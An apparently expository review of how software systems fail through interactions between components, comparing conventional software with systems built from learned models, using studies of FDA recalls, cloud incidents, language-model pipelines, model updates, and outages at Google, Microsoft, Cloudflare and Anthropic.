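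Kuhn and colleagues examined 15 years of FDA recalls of medical devices with software. Of 342 recalls, 109 had enough information to count the conditions needed to trigger the failure. In 97% of those, testing every pair of settings would have exposed the flaw, and the most complex failure needed four conditions. They also analysed 329 error reports from a NASA data system under development, and compared the results with earlier work on a web browser and a web server. No failure in any of these sets needed more than six conditions.

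The numbers matter because nobody can test every combination. A device with 20 inputs and 10 possible values for each has 10²⁰ combinations. But a single test sets all 20 inputs at once, so it covers 190 pairs of inputs. Each pair has 100 possible combinations of values, so covering them all takes at least 100 tests, and one tool generated a set of 180 that does. Covering every combination of values for any four inputs takes at least 10,000 tests, and perhaps 20,000 in practice, which a computer can generate and run.

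These figures measure interaction between input conditions, not between components. The Ariane 5 failure needed only one condition, a horizontal velocity higher than Ariane 4's. On the warship USS *Yorktown*, a single zero in a database field caused a division by zero that crashed the local network and disabled the ship. In the microwave example, by contrast, both conditions could affect the same small piece of code. The NIST results therefore cannot show what share of accidents come from interaction between components. They do suggest that such accidents do not always require a rare coincidence, and that testing the whole system under a few new conditions might often reveal them.

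The 97% is probably too high for medical devices as a whole, because two-thirds of the recalls lacked enough detail to count and these may have been the harder cases. *The Relationship Between Software Bug Type and Number of Factors Involved in Failures* (Kacker, Kuhn and Ratliff, 2016) found that bugs that are hard to reproduce tend to need more conditions to trigger them. Kuhn and colleagues also warn that testing combinations may work less well for software that depends on the order and timing of events. The Therac-25's editing fault depended on both.

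### From shares to rates

A company's complete incident records over a known period come closer to providing a rate. Eldenk and Çetin (2025), in *Incidents During Microservice Decomposition*, examined 107 incidents at their employer, Carbon Health, which runs about 100 medical clinics in the United States. The records cover June 2020 to February 2025 and average about 23 incidents a year.

Seventeen of the 107 incidents (16%, or 3.6 a year) involved a "breaking change", an update that unintentionally made one part of the software incompatible with another. This category is the closest to interaction, but as with the data-format mismatches at Azure, some of these incidents may have been component failures. Other categories may also contain interactions, such as errors that arose because one part of the system had not yet received another's data.

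From 2021, Carbon Health moved some features out of its single large program into more than 20 smaller ones, called microservices, that communicate over a network. Breaking changes stayed at three or four a year from 2021 to 2024, although they should have increased if more separate parts meant more interaction accidents. But incidents from moving and reorganising code rose from none in 2021 to 13 in 2022, then fell to three by 2024. The number of developers also rose from about 10 to 100 and then fell to 30, and the pandemic put the system under heavy load in 2021. These changes make it impossible to isolate the effect of splitting the program.

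The cloud studies give similar rough rates if one counts incidents per year for a whole provider:

| What one counts | Incidents | Period | Incidents per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS: major outages that were metastable | at least 4 | about 10 years | at least 0.4 |
| Carbon Health: incidents with a breaking change | 17 | 4.75 years | 3.6 |
| Azure: high-severity incidents from data-format mismatches | about 24 | 6 months | about 47 |

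Azure had about 280 high-severity incidents in six months, or 560 a year, whereas AWS had about 1.5 major outages a year. The companies and periods differ, but the main reason for the gap is probably that the AWS figure covers only outages serious enough for a public summary, while the Azure figure includes incidents that customers never noticed. The figures therefore do not show that Azure is over 100 times as accident-prone as AWS. A comparison between conventional software and software with learned components could go wrong in the same way if their records used different thresholds for counting incidents.

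The rates also do not account for exposure, because none of these studies reports how many service-years or machine-hours its count covers. NATS's record of one stoppage in more than 15 million flight plans has a clearer denominator, but it covers only one program.

Some researchers have counted faults per program instead. In *Cross-System Interaction Failures*, Xu and Sun describe tests of controllers for Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines. A controller compares the state of a system with the state its operator asked for, and makes changes until they match. One test tool interrupted controllers or fed them outdated information, and exposed 46 serious bugs in 10 popular controllers. A second tool tested controllers together with the applications they manage and found 56 in 11, so each tool found about five per controller. One controller crashed after deleting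 a container but before deleting its storage, and never deleted the storage after restarting. Deliberate testing provoked these faults, and nobody knows how often each would have done harm in normal use.

The surveys indicate that conventional software regularly fails through interaction. Depending on the definition, interaction accounts for between 8% and 27% of the serious incidents in the cloud and at Carbon Health, and because the samples are small, the share among major outages could be a third or more. But most of these figures are shares of incidents selected for their severity or documentation, so they don't measure how often such failures happen.

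## What specifications do for composition, and what learned components change

Specifications let engineers divide a large program into parts that different people can write and test separately. If every part gives the correct output for every input its specification allows, and passes on only what the next part's specification allows, the whole program will be correct too. Many of the failures in the cloud providers' records began where this reasoning failed between two parts. Engineers may not be able to apply this reasoning to a learned component at all, because nobody has written down the correct output for every input.

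### A tax return in three parts

*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (Kästner, Kang and Apel, 2021) illustrates the reasoning with a program that prepares tax returns. One part adds up the taxpayer's income, another works out the deductions, and a third writes the return. Suppose the income is $50,000 but the income part reports $60,000, and the deductions part then grants the deduction that is right for someone who earns $60,000. An engineer can find the faulty part by checking each part's output against the input it received. The deductions part handled its input correctly, so only the income part needs fixing.

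Kästner and colleagues add that fixing such a bug should never make the system less correct. A fix can still make the final output wrong if it exposes a second bug. If the income part omits $500 of bank interest and the deductions part omits a $500 allowance, the two errors cancel out and the tax is right. Fixing only the income part makes the tax wrong, but the error in the deductions part was already there, and an engineer who knows what the deductions should be can find it.

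### Features that interfere with each other

A feature interaction is unexpected behaviour that appears when separately developed functions run together. In the standard example, from telephone networks, call forwarding sends a call to another number when the line is busy, while call waiting alerts the person on the line to the new caller. If someone has both features and a second call comes in, both apply, and neither feature's specification determines which should handle the call. According to Kästner and colleagues, the problem drew researchers' attention in the early 1990s, when phone networks were gaining features from many manufacturers and developers could no longer foresee how the features would combine.

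A better specification cannot always prevent an interaction accident, as two plugins for the blogging program WordPress show. One plugin replaces the code "[:weather:]" with a weather report, and the other replaces ":]" with a smiling face. If the smiley plugin runs first, it replaces the ":]" at the end of the weather code, and the weather plugin no longer recognises the code. The developers could specify that each plugin needs the unaltered blog post, but then nobody could use two plugins together. If they instead allowed for any earlier alteration, they could promise almost nothing about the result.

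Parts can also affect each other through the physical world, like the heater and the motorised window that kept each other running. Kästner and colleagues quote the requirements researcher Michael Jackson: "the physical world has no compositionality." They add a ceiling fan to this example, which moves the heater's warm air towards the open window. To specify each controller's effect on the room's temperature, an engineer would need to know the layout of the house, how air moves through it, and what the other controllers do.

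The number of possible interactions also grows quickly. A system with *n* parts has *n*(*n* − 1)/2 pairs and 2^*n* subsets of any size:

| Parts | Pairs | Subsets |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 45 | 1,024 |
| 30 | 435 | 1,073,741,824 |

(The subsets include the empty one and the single parts, which cannot interact, but leaving these out removes only 11 subsets for ten parts and 31 for thirty.) One engineer spending ten minutes on each pair could examine all 435 pairs of thirty parts in about 73 hours. Testing every subset of those parts would take a computer 34 years at one subset per second. The order in which plugins run also matters, and ten plugins can run in more than 3.6 million orders.

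Engineers therefore cannot check everything, and Kästner and colleagues write in a shorter version of the article that imperfect divisions work most of the time anyway. Designers can limit how parts affect each other, as Android does by stopping apps from reading each other's files. They can also decide in advance how to settle conflicts. In a self-driving car, cruise control, emergency braking and the map may each propose a different speed, and the car can always take the lowest. Such a rule works even for conflicts that nobody foresaw, but it has to suit the task. The lowest speed is usually the safest for a car, but there is no equivalent rule for two plugins that rewrite the same text.

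### Where proofs stop

Some developers write a specification so precisely that a computer can check a proof that the program meets it. *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) examined three research prototypes built this way, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each keeps copies of data on several machines and uses a protocol, a set of rules for exchanging messages, to keep the copies consistent. The study found 16 bugs: 11 in the code that connects the proved part to the network, the disk and other outside resources, three in the tools that check the proofs and build the programs, and two in specifications.

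The Verdi server, for example, assumed that one read from the network would return a client's whole request, and it crashed when the operating system returned only part of it. Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but the network could deliver a message twice, and the server would then reapply an old update over a newer one. Code generated from Verdi's proof could also crash, because the proof did not cover memory use. In IronFleet, if the proof checker crashed, another tool could report that any program had passed, even one that asserted something false. As in the dispute over contracts for Ariane 5, the problem lay in the assumptions about the surroundings.

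The proofs were still valuable. Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, although they searched for more than eight months and looked specifically for them. In a sample of one year's bug reports from four unverified systems, they found 12. The unverified systems are larger and have many more users, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that boundary faults make up such a large share of the bugs in the verified systems partly because the proofs had removed other kinds.

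### Parts without a list of right answers

Developers often use learning because they cannot write the rules themselves. For example, no rule determines which sentence correctly describes a photograph, and two people may disagree about a caption. Even when there is a right answer, developers expect a learned component to miss it sometimes. A component with 95% accuracy can get a photograph wrong and still be performing as expected, whereas a tax program that gets one valid return wrong has a bug.

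Accuracy figures do not combine the way specifications do. Suppose three components are each right 95% of the time, and the whole is right only when all three are. The whole is then right 85% of the time if their errors never coincide, about 86% if their errors are independent, and 95% if their errors always coincide. The components' separate figures can't be used to tell which case applies. Those figures also may not hold inside the system, where a component receives another component's output instead of the inputs its developers tested.

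The losses can be much larger in systems built from language models. Bu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *The Decomposition Tax*, had models solve mathematics problems in four stages, with each stage seeing only the message from the stage before. They then ran the same stages again but also showed each one the original problem. Gemma-3-12B, a fairly small model, solved 15.0% of the problems without this addition, 55.5% with it, and 79.5% when it did the whole job in a single step. In a separate check on other problems, they added text of similar length with the words of the problem blanked out, and this recovered none of the lost accuracy, so the stages had needed the content of the problem.

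Much of the loss depended on what one stage passed to the next. In a three-stage version, Gemma-3-12B lost 36.5 percentage points when the instruction was to list the numbers given and the question asked. When the instruction also asked for "every relationship stated between them", the loss fell to 7.0 points. For example, if Ann has three times as many apples as Ben, and Ben has four, listing the numbers 3 and 4 without that relationship does not show whether to add or multiply.

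A hand-written program that passed on only the numbers would fail too, so this is partly an ordinary design mistake. Adding one phrase fixed most of it. However, such losses are hard to predict. Bu and colleagues wrote a rule to predict which stage would lose accuracy, but it failed when they tested it on two new pipelines. All their models were small, with at most 24 billion parameters (the numbers set during training), and larger ones may lose less. But newer models of that size also lose accuracy. Gemma-4-12B, for example, solves 86.5% of the problems in a single step but lost 37.0 points in the four-stage pipeline.

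Passing a test in isolation doesn't guarantee that a component will work in combination either. *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition* (2026) took tasks that a model had solved three times out of three, put several in one request, and reports that accuracy fell on all but two sets of tasks, which required little reasoning. This selection could explain some of the drop, since a model that solves a task only 80% of the time will still pass three tries in a row about half the time. But the design is reasonably close to what engineers do when they test parts separately and then assemble them.

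Developers can try to supply the missing specification in the prompt, the written instructions that a language model receives. In *What Prompts Don't Say*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) drew up 60 requirements for three jobs, such as giving travel advice. In 41.1% of cases where a prompt left out a requirement, models still met it more than 98% of the time. A conventional tax program does not get worse at adding up income when someone specifies how to print the address, but adding every requirement to the prompt made models follow each one less reliably, with accuracy falling by as much as 19%.

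### Which part is to blame

An older system for captioning photographs has become the standard example of unclear blame. Nushi, Kamar and colleagues (2016), in *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures*, studied it as a chain of three learned components:

1. A detector looks at the photograph and lists words for what it may contain, each with a score.
2. A language model, which cannot see the photograph, writes 500 likely captions from those words.
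3. A reranker compares the captions with the photograph and picks the best.

Given a photograph of a "diaper cake", a baby shower gift made of nappies, the system produced the caption "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The detector listed a blender that was not there, but with a low score of 0.57. The language model generated the odd sentence but ranked it below 107 others. The reranker picked it despite the detector's low score. Each component performed rather badly, but none broke a specification, because none had one that covered this photograph. If such a caption caused an accident, investigators would struggle to class the accident as a component failure or an interaction accident.

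Blame is easier to divide over many photographs than for a single one. Nushi and colleagues paid people to correct each component's output for 1,000 photographs, ran the rest of the system on the corrected output, and asked people to judge the captions:

| Component corrected | Satisfactory captions | Gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.8% | – |
| Detector | 68.0% | 10.2 |
| Language model | 59.3% | 1.5 |
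| Reranker | 73.6% | 15.8 |
| All three | 86.9% | 29.1 |

The three separate gains add up to 27.5 points, close to the 29.1 from correcting everything. The system's designers had expected the detector to matter most, but the experiment, which cost $1,850, gave them a good reason to start with the reranker. An average can hide photographs on which two corrections helped or hindered each other, but the experiment shows that engineers can manage a system of learned parts without determining which part caused every error.

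Knowing which component caused a failure does not always tell engineers how to fix it. In *Diagnosis Is Not Prescription*, Yoon and Kim (2026) studied an online shop's customer service system made of four language-model steps. One step, the router, chooses which tool to use next, such as looking up an order. Replacing the router's output with a more capable model's helped more than doing the same for any other step. But adding five examples of corrected mistakes to the router's prompt made the system worse with two of the three model families they tried.

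Yoon and Kim suggest that the later steps had adapted to the router's usual mistakes, so changing its output made them work less well, but another of their results makes this doubtful. When they replaced the router's output with the correct action, the system improved greatly in both families they tested this way, so the later steps could handle correct output. The five examples may have failed to improve the router's choices.

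### When a better part makes the whole worse

The captioning system is a clearer case. For a photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses on a keyboard, the detector's list wrongly included "computer", and the system wrote "A teddy bear sitting on top of a computer". When people corrected the list, the new caption described a person wearing glasses and holding a teddy bear. The language model assigned a low probability to a bear wearing glasses, so the system added a person who was not in the photograph.

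Such reversals were uncommon enough that correcting the detector still helped overall. But correcting only the words for activities, such as "holding", lowered the share of satisfactory captions from 57.8% to 57.1%, a difference that chance could explain.

A worse and less visible problem can arise when developers train one component on another's output. Sculley, Holt and colleagues drew on their experience at Google to explain how in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. Training fits a component to its inputs as they are, including any systematic errors. Suppose a thermometer reads 2°C too high, and a heating controller learns from people's adjustments that they are comfortable when the thermometer shows 22°C, which is really 20°C. If someone repairs the thermometer, the controller will keep the room at a true 22°C, 2°C warmer than people want.

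A programmer could have caused the same trouble by writing "subtract 2" into a conventional controller. But a colleague could find that line before repairing the thermometer, whereas nothing in a trained controller is labelled as a correction for a faulty thermometer. The engineer repairing the thermometer may not even know that the controller uses it. Sculley and colleagues call systems that quietly rely on a model's output "undeclared consumers", and note that conventional software has them too.

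A component can also work well on its own but make the whole system less reliable. *QUIVER* (2026) describes a commercial language-model pipeline in which a step that sorted search results added about twice as much random variation as the next-noisiest step. Tests of that step alone would have shown it working as intended. When the team removed it, the system's answers became better and more consistent.

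### One change, many different outputs

Another difference is that training sets all of a model's internal numbers together, so changing one input can alter how the model uses the others. Sculley and colleagues call this "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Suppose deliveries take 2 minutes per kilometre plus 1 minute per traffic light, and most routes have about three lights per kilometre. A model trained only on distance will predict about 5 minutes per kilometre. If engineers add the number of lights as an input and retrain the model, the time it adds for each kilometre drops to 2 minutes. Its prediction for 10 kilometres of motorway with no lights then falls from 50 minutes to 20.

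The new prediction is correct, but another program may depend on the old one. If someone had noticed the error on motorways and set the scheduling program to subtract 30 minutes, it would now calculate that the parcel arrives 10 minutes before it leaves. Sculley and colleagues warn about "correction cascades", in which models are trained to correct other models. With several layers of corrections, improving any one model can make the system worse.

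A model's average accuracy can rise despite this kind of damage. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) studies "negative flips", questions that an old version of a model answered correctly and a new version gets wrong. Suppose the old version answers 800 of 1,000 questions correctly, and the new version gets 60 of those 800 wrong but 110 of the other 200 right. Accuracy rises by 5 percentage points, to 85%, but users lose 7.5% of the correct answers they could rely on.

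Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026), in *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, measured such losses in models that grade how well a passage answers a search query. They kept the prompt the same and changed only the model. Replacing Gemini Flash Lite 3.1 with version 3.5 raised agreement with human graders from 46.8% to 54.1% on one collection of queries. Across both collections, however, the newer version misjudged 5.7% of the cases that the older one had judged correctly. Replacing GPT-4o Mini with GPT-5 Mini lowered agreement from 55.8% to 35.6% with one prompt and raised it from 39.0% to 45.1% with another. Random variation probably does not explain these changes, because repeated runs of the Gemini Flash models gave almost the same overall scores. But human grades are matters of judgement, so some of the lost agreement may be harmless.

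Behaviour that nobody asked for in writing is especially easy to lose. Yang and colleagues found that after a model update, accuracy fell by more than 20% on 5.9% of the requirements missing from a prompt, almost twice the share for requirements the prompt stated. One minor update to GPT-4o made it 48% less likely to write text that was easy to skim. Any reader or program that relied on that layout would have had no written warning that it might change.

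Model updates have also disrupted a commercial product. *Prompt Migration* (2025) describes a business search application from the company Tursio, whose prompts passed every test with one version of GPT-4, 98% with GPT-4.1, and 97.3% with GPT-4.5. The developers had refined the prompts on the older model, so some failures were likely even if the newer models were just as good.

Updates to conventional software break things too, as the incidents at Carbon Health showed. But a programmer who edits the rule for bank interest can usually confirm that the rule for printing addresses is unaffected. Engineers who retrain a model can't, so they have to test everything again. They can avoid surprises by keeping the old version until they have checked the new one, as Sculley and colleagues suggest, although the old version may become out of date. Companies that rent a model have less control, because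 its provider may change it without telling them. The harm from this mechanism therefore depends largely on how people manage updates.

### How much of this is new

Kästner and colleagues conclude that machine learning may push these problems further but that they are "not fundamentally new". They point out that practising engineers almost never have the strong, formal specifications found in textbooks. Accidents in conventional software support this point. The Therac-25's software had hardly any documented specification, and Ariane 5's inertial units met a specification that left out the rocket's trajectory.

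Much of a system with learned components is conventional software. Sculley and colleagues estimate that learning code may be as little as 5% of a mature system, with the rest connecting it to everything else. As a warning, they cite the trading firm Knight Capital, which lost $465 million in 45 minutes, apparently because obsolete code behaved unexpectedly, a failure that can also occur in a system with no learned components.

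Learned components may even prevent some interaction accidents by tolerating odd or faulty input. A single odd flight plan stopped both of NATS's systems, but the captioning system's language model usually wrote acceptable sentences from a list that contained mistakes. In the pipeline *QUIVER* describes, the answer-writing step typically reduced disturbances from the previous step to about 30% of their original size. However, people may not notice a fault while a later component is making up for it.

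Learning can also reduce the number of parts. Engineers divide conventional programs into parts because nobody can keep all of a large program in mind, but Kästner and colleagues note that learning algorithms do not have this limit. Baidu's self-driving system Apollo used 18 models, which makes 153 pairs of models to check. Other researchers have trained a single model to steer directly from sensor data, which leaves no pairs to check. The interactions then take place inside one model, where they are harder to inspect.

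Some evidence suggests that interactions inside simple models are limited. NIST found that most software failures are triggered by a combination of only a few conditions, and Khadka, Shree and colleagues (2024) tested whether learned models show a similar pattern. They estimated how much each input contributed to a prediction, then looked for the smallest set of inputs that determined it. For most predictions, a subset of the inputs was enough. If that is true more widely, tests that cover combinations of a few inputs could work for learned components too. But they used three simple kinds of model on tables of data about incomes, mushrooms and breast cancer. The inputs that matter may also differ between predictions, and a photograph has millions of inputs.

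On balance, the evidence favours Kästner and colleagues' view that these kinds of problem existed before learned components. Conventional software also has hidden dependencies, errors that cancel out and updates that break other programs. The experiments with language models show that these problems can be severe, but not how much worse learning makes them. None of the experiments included a hand-written system on the same task for comparison, and they measured wrong answers rather than accidents.

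Their argument is weakest in its claim that engineers can, in principle, write a missing specification when they need one. This is true of tax software, where engineers can consult the law, and of phone features, where companies can agree on which one should take a call. But nobody can write down the correct caption for every photograph. That difficulty comes from the task, not from the learned component, because a programmer writing captioning software by hand would have no specification either.

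The marginal increase concerns jobs that conventional software could do instead, and many of these have a known right answer. The parcel company can check both hand-written rules and a neural network against the address printed on the label, and it can assign blame for a misread label in the same way. With the network, it can no longer work out from the rules which labels will cause trouble, and it has to test all of them again after retraining. Missing specifications, as in the captioning example, would therefore add less to the accident rate in such jobs than they might elsewhere, but the risks from retraining would remain.

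## Outage records of services that run learned models

When a service built around a learned model goes down, the operator's records may show whether the model or the conventional software around it caused the outage. Engineers at Google and Microsoft have sorted outages by cause.

### Fifteen years of one Google pipeline

*How ML Breaks* (Papasian and Underwood, 2020) examines the outages of one of Google's largest and oldest machine-learning pipelines. Such a pipeline is a chain of programs that gathers data, converts it into a form a model can learn from, repeatedly retrains the model, and delivers each new version to the programs that use it. Drawing on almost 15 years of experience, Papasian and Underwood classified the outages by whether machine learning caused them and by whether they happened because the pipeline was spread over many machines. Most of the outages had causes other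 than machine learning.

Huyen (2022) reports in *Data distribution shifts and monitoring* that 60 of 96 outages had causes not directly related to machine learning, which leaves 36, or 37.5%. *Demystifying ML in Production*, a later Google talk by McGlohon, describes 30% of outages as "inherent to ML" and 40% as "inherent to distributed systems". An outage can be related to machine learning without being inherent to it, which might explain the lower figure. McGlohon's two categories can also overlap, so the share of outages in neither category could range from 30%, if there was no overlap, to 60%, if every machine-learning outage was also a distributed-systems outage.

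Many of the 60 outages had familiar causes, such as a scheduler running the pipeline's tasks wrongly or a program joining data from several sources incorrectly. McGlohon lists unexpected interactions between systems among the usual causes and does not regard them as specific to machine learning. The 37.5% is a share of all outages, and neither she nor Huyen says how many of those were interaction accidents.

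Huyen treats Google's 60 outages as software failures that would also have happened without machine learning. That depends on what the system would have looked like without it. Suppose a shop ranks its advertisements with a learned model, and the program that matches clicks to purchases for the model's training data fails. Matching records is conventional work, so the outage counts as unrelated to machine learning. But if the shop had ranked advertisements by a fixed rule, such as highest bid first, it might not have needed the matching program. The outage would then belong in the marginal increase, which includes accidents in conventional software that exists only to serve the model. Some of the 60 outages may be of this kind.

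The 96 outages average about 6 a year over 15 years, or nearly 10 a year if the record covers only the "decade" in the talk's subtitle. Calculating a rate ratio would also require a count of outages in a similar pipeline without learned components. Huyen expects the machine-learning share of failures to rise as companies get better tools for the conventional parts. But as with the parcel company's sorting machines, a higher share would not necessarily mean more failures.

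### Generative AI services at Microsoft

Google's pipeline dates from before large language models became widespread. Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, studied incidents at Microsoft from June 2020 to February 2024. The services include Azure OpenAI, through which customers use the GPT models. Chen and colleagues looked for root causes in a set of high-severity incidents that engineers had explained in detail:

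| Root cause | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 27.2% | The processors that run the models (GPUs) wear out |
| Configuration | 24.5% | During maintenance, engineers set up far too few copies of a model |
| Code | 21.5% | A program accepts a badly formatted dataset and passes it on |
| External usage | 14.1% | A customer's inefficient queries overload the service |
| Operations | 12.7% | Staff use expired credentials |

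These shares add up to 100%, and no category covers a model that simply answers badly. Such an incident would have to be put in another category or left out of the set.

Chen and colleagues also gave each incident one main symptom. In 49.8% of cases, the service was slow or failing, and in 35.7% something failed to deploy, such as a customer's own version of a model. In the remaining 14.5%, the service ran without errors but its output was invalid. Most of these incidents involved poor answers, and the rest involved faults in the filters that block harmful text. Invalid output can come from faults outside the model. For example, a faulty GPU can make a sound model produce gibberish, and a deployment program can ignore an error and leave an invalid model in service.

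To see how AI incidents differ from others, Chen and colleagues compared them with incidents from Microsoft's other cloud services:

| | Generative AI services | Other services |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents that people detected, not monitors | 38.3% | 13.7% |
| False alarms among incidents that monitors detected | 11.0% | 3.8% |
| Average time to mitigate (in undisclosed units) | 1.12 | 0.65 |
| Incidents that engineers mitigated with an improvised fix | 22.4% | 54.7% |

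AI incidents took about 1.7 times as long to mitigate as other incidents. The comparison cannot show whether AI services fail more often, because Chen and colleagues deliberately collected the same number of incidents from each group. Microsoft's policy also kept them from publishing the actual counts.

The AI services were also new. Almost half (45.9%) were still in development or preview, and many of their monitors had been adapted from tools for other kinds of service. For every 100 incidents that monitors reported, the AI services had about 26 different monitors, compared with 74 for other services. New conventional services might have had the same trouble.

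Invalid output is hard for a monitor to detect, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap in detection. Even if people had found every incident with invalid output, they would still have found about 28% of the rest, twice the 13.7% for other services. This estimate is rough because the 14.5% share with invalid output comes from severe incidents, while the 38.3% share found by people comes from incidents of all kinds.

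Growth is another possible explanation for many failures. After the release of GPT-4 in March 2023, the number of incidents rose to nearly ten times its level in the GPT-3.5 period, as millions of people began to use the models. Growth still seems to matter. IEEE ComSoc's *Ookla* (2026) reports 51 days of marked disruption at four AI services in early 2026, of which Anthropic's Claude accounted for 39, Gemini for seven, Copilot for three and ChatGPT for two. All four services run large language models, so using a learned model can't explain the twentyfold difference between them. IEEE ComSoc attributes Claude's total to rapid adoption and scaling.

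### 156 severe incidents in three months

Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, classified all 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 on a Microsoft platform that runs trained models for customers. The inference engine, the program that loads a model and runs customers' requests through it, accounted for 94 (60%). Infrastructure accounted for 31 (20%), model configuration for 25 (16%), and operations for 6 (4%). Only about five incidents (3%) involved invalid output, and Ranganathan and colleagues traced those to misconfiguration too.

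By this count, almost every severe incident came from conventional software or hardware. But serving the models put unusual strain on these conventional parts. Timeouts and exhausted resources made up 69% of the engine failures, or about 65 of the 156 incidents. In *An Empirical Study of Automation Gaps in LLM Serving Systems*, Ranganathan, Ma and colleagues attribute the engine failures to many simultaneous requests and to prompts of widely varying length.

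Some of the timeouts look like interaction accidents. When a request took a long time, the customer-facing program timed out and reported an error, although the program behind it later finished the job successfully. Engineers dealt with this partly by sending answers in pieces as the model produced them, which kept the connection active. For one customer, timeouts fell from 2.72% of requests in February 2025 to 0.01% in May. A slow database query can cause the same mismatch in conventional software, but language models may cause it more often because a single request can take so long.

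In another case, the learned component triggered the failure more directly. When the platform was busy, speech models occasionally produced malformed output, and the conventional programs that read it failed with server errors. An engineer could attribute the failure to the load, the model or the program that could not handle the malformed output.

Ranganathan and colleagues assigned each incident a single cause, whichever appeared first in the incident's summary. If faulty machines exhausted the engine's resources, the incident counted as an infrastructure failure, but if the machines were healthy and the engine was overloaded, it counted as an engine failure. In a check on 31 incidents, a second round of labels agreed with the first about 90% of the time. This shows that engineers can apply the rule consistently, but a rule that records only one cause is unsuitable for counting interaction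 accidents, in which at least two parts matter.

Monitors detected 74% of these incidents before customers reported them. In the earlier Microsoft study, the figure was 61.7% for AI services and 86.3% for others. The increase from 61.7% to 74% fits the idea that monitoring was poor because the services were new. However, the 74% figure covers only severe incidents on one platform, and those may be easier to detect.

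### How many of the failures were interactions

Chen and colleagues class 6.3% of the severe AI incidents as "cross-system bugs", and Tang and colleagues found that 20% of public reports on ordinary cloud outages described cross-system interaction failures. The two groups counted different things, so their percentages are not evidence that AI services have a third as many such failures.

Chen and colleagues counted only code bugs that engineers had to fix by changing several services. The mismatch between Spark and HDFS over the size of compressed files would not count, because developers fixed it by changing Spark alone. Tang and colleagues instead counted cases where two systems failed to work together, regardless of which one developers later changed.

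Other categories in the Microsoft study probably contain interactions too. In 6.4% of incidents, someone updated one component's configuration and made it incompatible with another component, or two versions of a setting conflicted. In another 6.7%, the code accepted data that did not meet the model's requirements. Adding both groups to the 6.3% gives 19.4%, almost the same as the figure for ordinary cloud outages. Some of these incidents may not be interactions, since a program that fails to check its input may simply have a bug. The total also leaves out infrastructure failures, some of which could be interactions. The share for AI services could therefore be well below 20% or above it.

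Comparing Microsoft's AI services with its earlier services avoids differences between companies. Mismatched data formats caused about 8% of Azure's high-severity incidents in 2018, and data that did not meet a model's requirements caused a similar share, 6.7%, in the AI services. The categories again differ, since the newer one includes missing data. But these figures provide no evidence that mismatched data causes a much larger share of severe incidents in services that use learned models.

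### Cloudflare's feature file

On 18 November 2025, a file meant for a learned model brought down much of Cloudflare, a company whose network carries traffic between websites and their visitors. The model gives each request a score that websites can use to block bots, which are programs that visit sites automatically. It takes into account a number of "features", or characteristics of the request, and a file tells it which ones to use. Cloudflare (2025) describes how this file caused the outage:

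1. At 11:05 UTC, engineers changed the permissions in a database. Users could now see the descriptions of some underlying tables that they had already been able to use indirectly.
2. Every five minutes, a program built a new feature file by asking the database for a list of columns. Its query did not say which set of tables it meant, because only one had been visible before. It now received duplicate entries from the underlying tables as well.
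3. Cloudflare's systems sent the enlarged file to every machine in the network.
4. The program that routes traffic had set aside memory for up to 200 features, although the model used only about 60. The new file contained more than 200.
5. The routing program had no code to handle this error, so it crashed, and visitors saw error pages.

(Cloudflare also says that the file doubled in size. Doubling 60 features gives only 120, and the company does not explain how the number passed 200.)

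The symptoms misled the engineers into suspecting an attack. Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's equipment, happened to go down as well. At 14:24, the engineers stopped the system from making new feature files, then restored an old one. Most traffic was flowing again by 14:30, about three hours after the first errors.

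Under Papasian and Underwood's scheme, this outage would probably count as unrelated to machine learning. The permissions change did what the engineers intended, and the query had worked while its assumption about visible tables held. As on the first Ariane 5, new conditions made an old assumption false, and an unhandled error shut the program down. Even a better-written routing program would have received a bad file, though one could call the missing error handling a component failure.

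Learning contributed at most indirectly to the crash. Cloudflare refreshes the feature file every few minutes and sends it across its network because bot operators change their tactics quickly. This left no time to inspect a bad file before it spread. But a filter with hand-written rules would need frequent updates for the same reason, and an oversized list of rules could have crashed the same program. The case is therefore weak evidence that learned components cause more interaction accidents, even though the file was made for a learned model.

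Cloudflare was moving traffic to a new version of its routing program, and only the new version crashed. The old version kept running but gave every request a bot score of zero. Websites still on the old version that had rules to block bots would have turned away many genuine visitors, without the server errors that appeared on Cloudflare's graph of the outage.

### Wrong answers that nobody reports

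*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of failures in services that run language models, calls these two kinds of failure "loud" and "silent". In a silent failure, the service reports success and passes its health checks, but its answer is wrong. *FailureAtlas* argues that silent failures are rare in outage reports because most operators cannot notice them. If so, outage records will make learned components look safer than they are.

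Even checking the answers may not reveal a fault, because a learned component is expected to make some mistakes. Suppose a translation program should be right 99% of the time, as in Huyen's example, and someone checks 100 translations and finds three mistakes. The accuracy may have dropped to 97%, but three or more mistakes would turn up in about 8% of such samples even if nothing had changed. A larger sample would show whether the accuracy had dropped, but would mean paying someone to check more translations.

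Normal variation in a model's answers can also hide faults in the conventional parts of a service. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had become worse or inconsistent. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) attributes this to three separate infrastructure bugs, whose effects at first looked like ordinary variation. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that some requests went to the wrong servers and some answers contained odd characters or broken code. Anthropic admitted that it had taken too long to notice the problems.

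A count by cause would correctly attribute this case to infrastructure, like many of the incidents at Microsoft, but it would leave out the model's contribution. The model did not cause the faults, but it probably made them last longer, because Claude's users had no correct answer to compare its output with. If a conventional program had started to put odd characters into invoices, its owners could have compared the invoices with the correct ones.

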